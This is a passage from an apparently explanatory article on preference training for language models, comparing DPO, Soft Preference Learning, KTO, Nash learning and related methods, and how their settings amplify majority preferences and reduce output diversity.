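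$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The best policy for two replies then becomes

$$\pi(A) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

and setting α equal to β recovers RLHF and DPO. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the model in the example gives A 76% of the time. That is close to the annotators' 80%, and the remaining gap is what is left of the reference model's influence.

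SPL can train on comparisons directly, as DPO does, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

With β = 0 the reference model drops out, which leaves CPL's loss for a single reply.

The ideal SPL policy is the DPO policy with every reply's probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. Slocum and colleagues therefore call α/β a global temperature. Unlike the sampling temperature t, which acts on one token at a time, the global temperature never changes which of two whole replies is more probable.

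High sampling temperatures also tend to produce gibberish. Suppose that at each step a model divides 99.9% of its probability equally among ten sensible tokens and spreads the other 0.1% over 50,000 nonsensical ones. Raising the temperature from t = 1 to t = 1.4 increases the share of nonsense tokens from one in a thousand to about one in thirteen. Slocum and colleagues show stories sampled from a DPO model at t = 1.4 that begin normally and break down into fragments of code.

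The theory doesn't guarantee that SPL avoids this. In the example, where the probabilities are the same at every step, flattening whole replies would produce exactly as much nonsense as flattening single tokens. SPL probably does better in practice because its loss involves only replies from the dataset, so training never directly raises the probability of gibberish.

### What SPL changed in practice

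Slocum and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and generated 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three measures of diversity, comparing SPL at global temperatures from 1 to 11 with DPO at sampling temperatures from 1 to 1.5. SPL gave the better trade-off in all nine plots. When they combined DPO with sampling rules that discard very unlikely tokens, SPL still beat every alternative in six of the nine. SPL's quality fell as its diversity rose, but its replies stayed mostly intelligible even at the highest global temperature.

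Variety should also help when a model can try a problem many times and a checker picks out any correct solution. In a second experiment, the researchers trained another Mistral model on general preference data and sampled 128 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school math questions. They graded each problem's difficulty by how many attempts a separate model needed.

| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, t = 1.1 | SPL, global temperature 1.1 |
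|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

SPL helped only on the hard problems, and only after many attempts. On MATH, a harder dataset, the best SPL setting solved 32% of the hardest problems in 128 attempts, compared with 28% for DPO, but DPO again did better on medium ones. Many attempts favor SPL on hard problems partly because raising the chance of success per attempt from 0.5% to 1% raises the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts from 47% to 72%, whereas halving a 30% chance makes almost no difference. DPO also wasted attempts, since 30% to 40% of its 128 solutions were repeats.

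That advantage did not hold consistently when the researchers discarded unlikely tokens while sampling from both models. DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems, and SPL did best on the hard MATH problems. A better sampling rule may work as well as a new training objective for modest increases in variety.

The third experiment measured calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU. DPO left the model worse calibrated than before preference training. Training with SPL at higher global temperatures made it better calibrated than the starting model, with about the same accuracy. This supports the idea that a small β contributes to overconfidence. But each answer was a single letter, and for a single token the global temperature and the sampling temperature have the same effect on an ideal DPO policy. Developers could therefore get much of this improvement by raising the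 sampling temperature, without retraining.

### Matching the reward model's preferences

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) ask what bonus would make the best policy proportional to exp(r), so that it reproduces people's choice frequencies exactly.

Suppose each reply earns its reward plus a bonus R that depends only on the policy's probability π for that reply. At the optimum, shifting a little probability between replies can't improve the total, so r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every reply. But matching people's choices requires r to equal ln π plus a constant. The two conditions agree only if

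$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\ln \pi + \text{constant}$$

and R = −ln π solves this equation. Other solutions differ only by terms that don't affect the best policy. The average of −ln π is the policy's entropy, so the answer is SPL with α = 1 and no reference model. Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing KL divergence with another divergence from the same general family doesn't remove the bias.

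Without a reference model, the bonus would also reward nonsense, so Xiao and colleagues apply it only to replies that resemble natural language. They measured the KL divergence between the trained policy and the distribution implied by the reward model. Compared with standard RLHF, their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller OPT model.

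The method clearly moved both policies in the intended direction, although neither came very close to matching the target. That target was the reward model, not the people whose preferences it was trained on, so a perfect match would have reproduced any errors in the shares the reward model had learned.

### Annotators may prefer familiar text

The p^(1/β) result explains how a majority grows, but it takes the majority as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators create many majorities by favouring familiar, predictable text. They call this typicality bias, and model it by adding w times ln π_ref to the true reward, where w measures the strength of the bias. The best policy is then

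$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + w/\beta}\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If w is positive, replies that were already likely gain probability at the expense of equally good replies that were not.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each reply's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, and found that the reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated w was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5.

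However, the estimates may overstate the bias, because equally correct replies can differ in quality. A predictable reply may also be clearer or better organised, and an annotator who rewards it for that reason isn't biased.

Typicality bias also needs a small β to do much damage. Suppose two replies are equally good, the reference model splits 60–40 between them, and w is 0.57. The bias gives the likelier reply 56% of annotators' votes instead of 50%. With β = 1, the trained model uses that reply 65% of the time, which is only slightly more than before training. With β = 0.1 the figure is 94%. (This applies the estimate to whole replies, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood per token, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.)

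### Much of the loss comes before DPO

If a small β were the main cause of repetitive answers, diversity should fall mostly during preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this by generating 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every training stage.

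The Think models reason at length before answering and learned by imitating 2.3 million examples from two other AI models. The Instruct models answer directly and learned from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Models | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
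|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses in the table came from imitation, which has no β and no comparisons, so the p^(1/β) result can't explain them. DPO's 23-point effect on the Instruct models is consistent with that result. The effect on the Think models was small, but that may only mean that DPO had little variety left to remove. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased the Think models' diversity. The two training paths also partly overlap, because the Instruct models started from the Think model that had finished imitation.

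RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive than it looks. On creative writing, the RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's diversity, but a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They received no training signal for stories, so there was little reason for their stories to change. The Think and Instruct models lost 63% of their diversity on the same task but won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model.

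Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among correct answers alone. By this measure, 38% of the fall in diversity remained on a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

On a different measure, DPO accounts for a larger share of the harm. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% for one option and 30% for the other, and measured how much probability the models put on the wrong options. For OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, this error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after imitation, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Imitation and DPO therefore added about the same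 amount of error. A Mistral model trained with imitation but, according to its public description, without RLHF had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model.

Preference training also doesn't restore variety lost during imitation, because the imitation-trained model usually becomes the reference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two replies have equal rewards, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between them at every β. If imitation left one of two equally rewarded answers 99 times as likely as the other, no choice of β in RLHF will change that ratio.

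### Models can also be too varied

Imitation copies the variety of the training examples, so it doesn't have to narrow a model. The Think models' examples came from only two sources. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four models on people's answers to three large social surveys. They measured how often two answers from a model matched and compared that with how often two people's answers matched.

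In a population that splits 80–20, two random people agree 68% of the time. A model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with itself 100% of the time, and dividing that by 68% gives a ratio of 1.47. A model that splits 50–50 is too varied, with a ratio of 0.74. Before this training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey answers, all four came close to 1.

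On programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues measured how similar two solutions were instead of whether they matched exactly. The models' typical ratios started anywhere from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' solutions varied more than those of human programmers. Imitation moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. The ratio measures only variety, so a model that split its answers 20–80 where people split 80–20 would still score a perfect 1.

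### Collapse without a majority

Even when all the acceptable answers have equal rewards, a small β can also cause collapse if the network can't represent the best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows this with strings of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A string earns a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens match, and 0 otherwise. Nine of the 27 possible strings earn a reward of 1. An unrestricted policy would keep the base model's relative probabilities among those nine.

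Dymetman's policy picks each token based only on the previous one, so the last token doesn't depend directly on the first. Repeating the same token is one way to get the reward. The trained policy produced 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases at β = 0.2, and 000 alone in 97% of cases at β = 0.1.

Other policies with the same limitation came much closer to the ideal mix, but the one Dymetman computed as a benchmark produced a valid string only about 39% of the time. A policy with this limitation had to collapse to produce valid strings reliably. Large language models are far less limited, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a proof about such models.

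Some training methods favour common answers even without that limitation. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has been given a correct answer to the same question. The copy assigns higher probabilities to replies that resemble that answer, which is usually a common one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) proves that the best policy under this method can widen the probability gap between two equally correct answers. In a small test with two equally good groups of actions, self-distillation settled on one group at every KL weight tested, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty kept both.

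### The missing answers are often still there

A model that never gives the minority's answer may still be able to state how common that answer is. When Jang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls, but when they asked it to describe such a distribution, it gave the correct shares. Its estimates of public opinion in surveys were also about twice as accurate when it predicted the shares directly as when it answered as one simulated respondent at a time.

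GPT-4o also picked 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It is unlikely that most annotators preferred 42, so not every repeated answer comes from amplifying a majority preference.

Zhang and colleagues use this gap between describing and sampling to get more diverse replies. They asked a model for five replies with a probability for each, which made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one reply at a time. The stated probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. People rated the diversity of pairs of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 with an ordinary prompt, 2.93 when the model wrote a list, and 3.01 when it added probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also reports that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers.

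### When the majority deserves a boost

Annotators can split 80–20 on a question with a right answer because of careless clicks. If each annotator independently picks the right reply 80% of the time, a model that copies them is wrong in one answer out of five. At β = 0.1, it is wrong about once in a million. Those are the odds we would give a reply that ten such annotators had all chosen. Slocum and colleagues compare this effect to a majority vote, and suggest noisy labels as one reason SPL worked best at settings between DPO and full proportionality.

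A majority vote helps only if the majority is right. If a shared misconception or an attractive style leads 60% of annotators to choose the worse reply, setting β = 0.1 cuts the better reply's share from 40% to under 2%.

If the split reflects real disagreement, the same setting almost removes the view held by a fifth of the population. If a million people asked the question, about one would see the minority's answer, compared with 200,000 under a proportional policy.

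Proportional answers don't necessarily serve the people who ask. Suppose each person wants to hear their own side, and the model doesn't know which side that is. Always giving the majority's answer satisfies the 80% in the majority. Choosing answers at random in proportion to the two sides satisfies only 68% of people, because some of the majority get the minority's answer and most of the minority still get the majority's. Proportional answers are more useful when someone sees many outputs together, as in a simulated survey, a list of story ideas or a batch of attempted proofs.

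Preference datasets mix factual questions with matters of taste and politics, and DPO normally applies one β to all of them. A developer could sharpen the model's answers to only the factual questions, but would first have to identify those questions, which can't be done from the annotators' choices alone.

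## Does it help to change the model, the temperature or the question?

IPO, label smoothing and Soft Preference Learning treat every label alike, whether an annotator gave it carefully or hastily. A developer who suspects some labels are worse than others could instead let the temperature vary between comparisons.

In DPO, setting β separately for each prompt could in principle correct uneven precision exactly. In the earlier example, setting β to 0.22 for the careful prompt and 0.041 for the rushed one would multiply the reference model's odds of the better reply by about 22,000 on both. But β has to rise in proportion to b, so the developer would have to know b for each prompt.

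### Adjusting β during training

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, set β from the model's own implicit rewards. For each batch of 64 comparisons, they average the implicit reward gap between the preferred and rejected replies. They then compare this average, M, with a running average M₀ from earlier batches:

$$\beta = \beta_0\left[1 + c\,(M - M_0)\right]$$

The starting value β₀ is usually 0.1, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, a batch whose average gap is 1 above the running average gets a β of 0.15. The method also leaves out a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs whose gaps are far from the average.

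The idea came from an experiment on HH-RLHF. With the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 42% to 33%. A higher β helped when the researchers replaced the rejected replies with text from a small model, which made the two replies in each pair easier to tell apart.

A wide implicit gap can mean either that annotators were precise or that one reply was much better. Raising β is right if the annotators were precise, but otherwise it shrinks a real difference in quality. All the pairs in a batch also share one β, so the method can't treat a careful comparison differently from a rushed one. Wu and colleagues tried a separate β for each pair, but on a mixture with 40% easy pairs, that version won 17% of comparisons, against 29% for ordinary DPO and 35% for the batch version.

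On HH-RLHF, β-DPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 51.5% to 57.1%, and that of a 410-million-parameter model from 26.2% to 30.2%. For the smaller model, leaving out unusual pairs by itself raised the win rate to 29.0%. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so the gains are evidence of better-liked replies, but only very indirect evidence that β followed the annotators' reliability.

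### Lowering b for labels that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary the choice precision itself. An AI judge looks at each comparison and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. The reward model then uses

$$b = \sigma\left(k\,(\theta - D)\right)$$

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply b falls around it. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.2 gets a b of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002, so the formula works almost like a switch that keeps or discards labels.

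The researchers used two collections of questions on which people tend to make known errors. One such question describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. The larger collection, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, and the smaller, BRU, has 205 questions covering eight.

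Horter and colleagues constructed the labels for these pairs without annotators, marking the biased answer as preferred three times for every time they marked the correct one. They also tried other ratios. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the trained model gave the correct answer on CogBias. Before this training, Mistral-7B answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

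| Biased labels for each correct one | b = 1 for every label | b lowered for suspect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixed values of b below 1 did no better than b = 1, as we would expect when every label gets the same b. On BRU, the method reached 49%, compared with about 10% for a fixed b. That was only eight points above the untrained model, a difference that was not statistically significant with 21 test questions.

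Lowering b for every label on a pair can't correct a bias, because the fitted reward still favours the option most annotators picked. If 60% of annotators pick A, the best-fitting reward gap favours A by 0.41 with b = 1 and by 0.81 with b = 0.5. The gap grows because a lower b assumes noisier choices, so a larger reward difference is needed to produce the same majority. When each pair has only one label, a low b does weaken the bias in practice, because the gradient is multiplied by b.

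The method worked because a quarter of the labels were correct and kept their full weight. Suppose a question has one correct label with D = 0.2 and three biased ones with D = 0.6. The best-fitting reward gap is then about 5.6 in favour of the correct answer, even though three of the four labels are against it. In one test on BRU, the researchers set b based only on how likely each question was to provoke a bias, so correct and biased answers to the same question had the same b. Accuracy was 9.4%, no better than with b = 1.

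If every annotator had made the same mistake, there would have been no correct labels on that question to amplify. Correcting for the bias would then require a model of how it changes choices. In the carpet example, a developer who knew the effect of length could subtract it and recover the 40% preference for A.

The method also depends on the judge. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points on each of the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point on the four where it was close to guessing. A judge that recognises the correct answer so reliably could perhaps have supplied the labels itself. The researchers compared their method only with fixed and random values of b, so we don't know whether it would beat using the judge's labels directly. Questions of taste have no correct answer to recognise, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an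 AI model reinterpret people's choices risks being paternalistic.

### Replacing comparisons with approval

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) changes the model of how people judge replies. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) train on single replies marked as good or bad. They use the idea from prospect theory that people value an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and become less sensitive to changes further from it. In experiments with money, the median person also weighs a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

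KTO measures gains by r, the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a reply and the reference model's. Its reference point z₀ is the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model, roughly estimated from replies in the same batch. The value of a reply is

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\left(\beta (r - z_0)\right) & \text{if someone marked it good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\left(\beta (z_0 - r)\right) & \text{if someone marked it bad} \end{cases}$$

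and training maximises the average value. The weights λ_D and λ_U allow for loss aversion, but both are 1 by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good replies a total weight between 1 and 1.5 times that of bad ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. They also think that people almost certainly value text differently from money. KTO's success is therefore not evidence that annotators follow prospect theory.

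The flattening of the curve matters more. When a label strongly contradicts the model, DPO gives the example the most weight, whereas KTO gives it almost none. In KTO, a reply marked good with β(r − z₀) = −5 gets about 3% of the maximum weight. This protects the model from mislabelled replies, but it can also prevent the model from learning correct labels that strongly contradict it.

KTO also discards the size of a majority. Suppose a share p of people mark a reply good, and write u for β(r − z₀). With both weights at 1 and z₀ held fixed, the average loss for that reply is

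$$p + (1 - 2p)\,\sigma(u)$$

If p is above one half, KTO's loss keeps falling as u rises, so 51% and 100% approval push the reply towards the same extreme, though at different speeds. DPO, by contrast, settles on a finite gap when annotators disagree. KTO could therefore make the exaggeration of majorities worse, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it resolves contradictory feedback in the majority's favour.

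They count this as an advantage when the reference model strongly favours the minority's reply. DPO's best policy can then still give that reply more often than the majority's, while each KTO step raises the odds of the majority's reply. But DPO also raises those odds relative to the reference model, so the two methods differ less than this comparison suggests.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on a dataset with AI-generated labels solved 53.5% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% after DPO. Replacing KTO's curve with the logarithmic one that DPO uses lowered the score to 42.5%. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset with human feedback, GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's replies to the dataset's own 65% of the time, against 60% for DPO, with overlapping margins of error. The researchers report that KTO had a larger advantage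 over DPO when people judged the replies.

KTO doesn't come first in other tests. When Wu and colleagues compared DPO, IPO, KTO and a game-based method on HH-RLHF, IPO did best until they added their changing β. KTO is still used where pairs are hard to collect or unsuitable. For example, *MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO's loss to train reasoning models to be more factual.

### Room for ties

A smaller change keeps the reward and lets annotators say that two replies are equally good. In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model with a threshold τ. With b = 1, the probabilities become

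$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - \tau), \qquad P(B \text{ over } A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A - \tau)$$

and the rest is the probability of a tie. With τ = 0.5, people call a tie 24% of the time when the rewards are equal and 11% of the time when they differ by 2. A tie is then evidence that the gap is small. A simpler approach counts each tie as half a vote for each reply, which also pulls the gap towards zero but makes no prediction about how often ties occur.

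Ties could help distinguish indifference from disagreement. Most people should call a tie if everyone finds two replies equally good, but few should if half firmly prefer one reply and half firmly prefer the other. A model with one threshold predicts 24% ties in both cases, because both have a reward gap of zero. To tell them apart, a developer would have to let the threshold vary or look at the tie rates directly. Allowing ties also doesn't let the model represent circular preferences, since each reply still has a single reward.

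### Preferences without a reward

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the single reward with a preference model that takes two replies together and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. The model can represent cycles because its predictions for different pairs don't have to fit one set of scores. Since there is no score to maximise, training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time.

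Suppose people prefer reply A to reply B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. A has the highest win rate against a reply drawn at random from the three, each equally likely, so IPO would favour A. But a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C. The equilibrium policy gives A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3. Against that mixture, each reply wins half the time.

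This approach preserves variety only when preferences form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, if one reply beats every other reply 51% of the time, the equilibrium always gives that reply. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of similar size produce a cycle among three replies. The equilibrium then uses all three about equally, and small changes in the groups' sizes alter it only slightly. Maximising a fitted reward instead gives one reply every time, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes can switch it to another.

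In practice, researchers keep the KL penalty. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives the same reason as for RLHF, that the learned model is accurate only near its training text. With the penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

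where P(y ≻ π | x) is the probability that people prefer y to a reply drawn from the policy itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players favour better actions without always choosing the best one. So the exponential policy survives even though the exponential model of human choice has gone.

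A small β still exaggerates majorities. If 80% of people prefer A to B and the reference model splits evenly, the equilibrium gives A 95% of the time at β = 0.1, while the corresponding DPO policy favors A by about a million to one. But at β = 0.01, the equilibrium also favors A heavily, by about 10 trillion to one. The two methods measure success on different scales, so the same β doesn't keep both policies equally close to the reference model.

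Munos and colleagues tested their approach on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best of their 12 variants won 59.8% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF, but only five won more than half. The variant trained by playing only against the starting model did worst, winning 15%. The researchers say they did not intend the experiment to show that either approach is better, partly because the two methods used different learned models and they had not tuned the settings closely.

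Nash learning is also less convenient, because a developer can't score a reply in isolation and training needs a supply of rival replies. It does have the worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved, but only if each user's choices follow Bradley–Terry.

### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also keep the model unchanged and bring people's answers closer to it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with human participants in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the delivery-van game from the earlier study of partial return and regret. All participants learned the game's rewards before comparing clips.

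Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on screen. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised labelling clips with feedback. A third group got no such training but, instead of "Which path do you prefer?", was asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage partial return, or which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage regret. The table shows how often labels matched the intended rule, first in the control group and then with each change.

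| Change | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training in the same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training in a different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing people the quantities had a large effect, but it requires knowing the reward that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Training people is more practical. Its effect carried over to a different game, about a spaceship, for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that regret training didn't carry over because people were tired, since those who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's answers already matched regret 73% of the time.

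Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random outcomes, one question was meant to draw attention to where the van would end up, but it moved answers towards regret. Each group had nine or ten people, except in the test that showed the quantities, where each had about 40. The statistical tests treated each person's 50 or so labels as separate observations, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results.

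In the case of partial return, it is doubtful that these labels are a better record of people's judgment. After the training, participants were asked which path had the highest "score so far" instead of which they preferred, and that is closer to arithmetic. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while participants trained on regret rated their agreement with the rule they had been taught at 6.3. People can evidently learn to apply a rule that they only half accept, and the resulting labels are convenient for the algorithm.

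The rewards learned from the labels support the same distinction. Regret training led to near-optimal driving more often than no training did, whereas partial-return training in the same game often led to poor driving, mainly, it seems, because the clips lacked comparisons needed to identify the reward under the partial-return model. One example is a comparison between a van that reaches its destination and one still on the road. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results, so getting people to follow a model doesn't help much if the reward can't be identified from the data under that model.

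Very good compliance would create a problem of its own, because the logistic model infers the size of the reward gaps from people's mistakes.

Researchers can check whether the labels in the van game lead to good driving because the rewards are known, but they can't do this for chatbot replies. If a developer tells annotators to ignore length, the instruction may remove a bias or hide a real wish for more detail. It would help to ask annotators afterwards whether they stand by their labels, and to have other people compare the finished models without being told to ignore length.

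Different questions can also yield different information. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where labels based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, while labels based on regret show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. They suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of label and identifying each kind for the learning algorithm.
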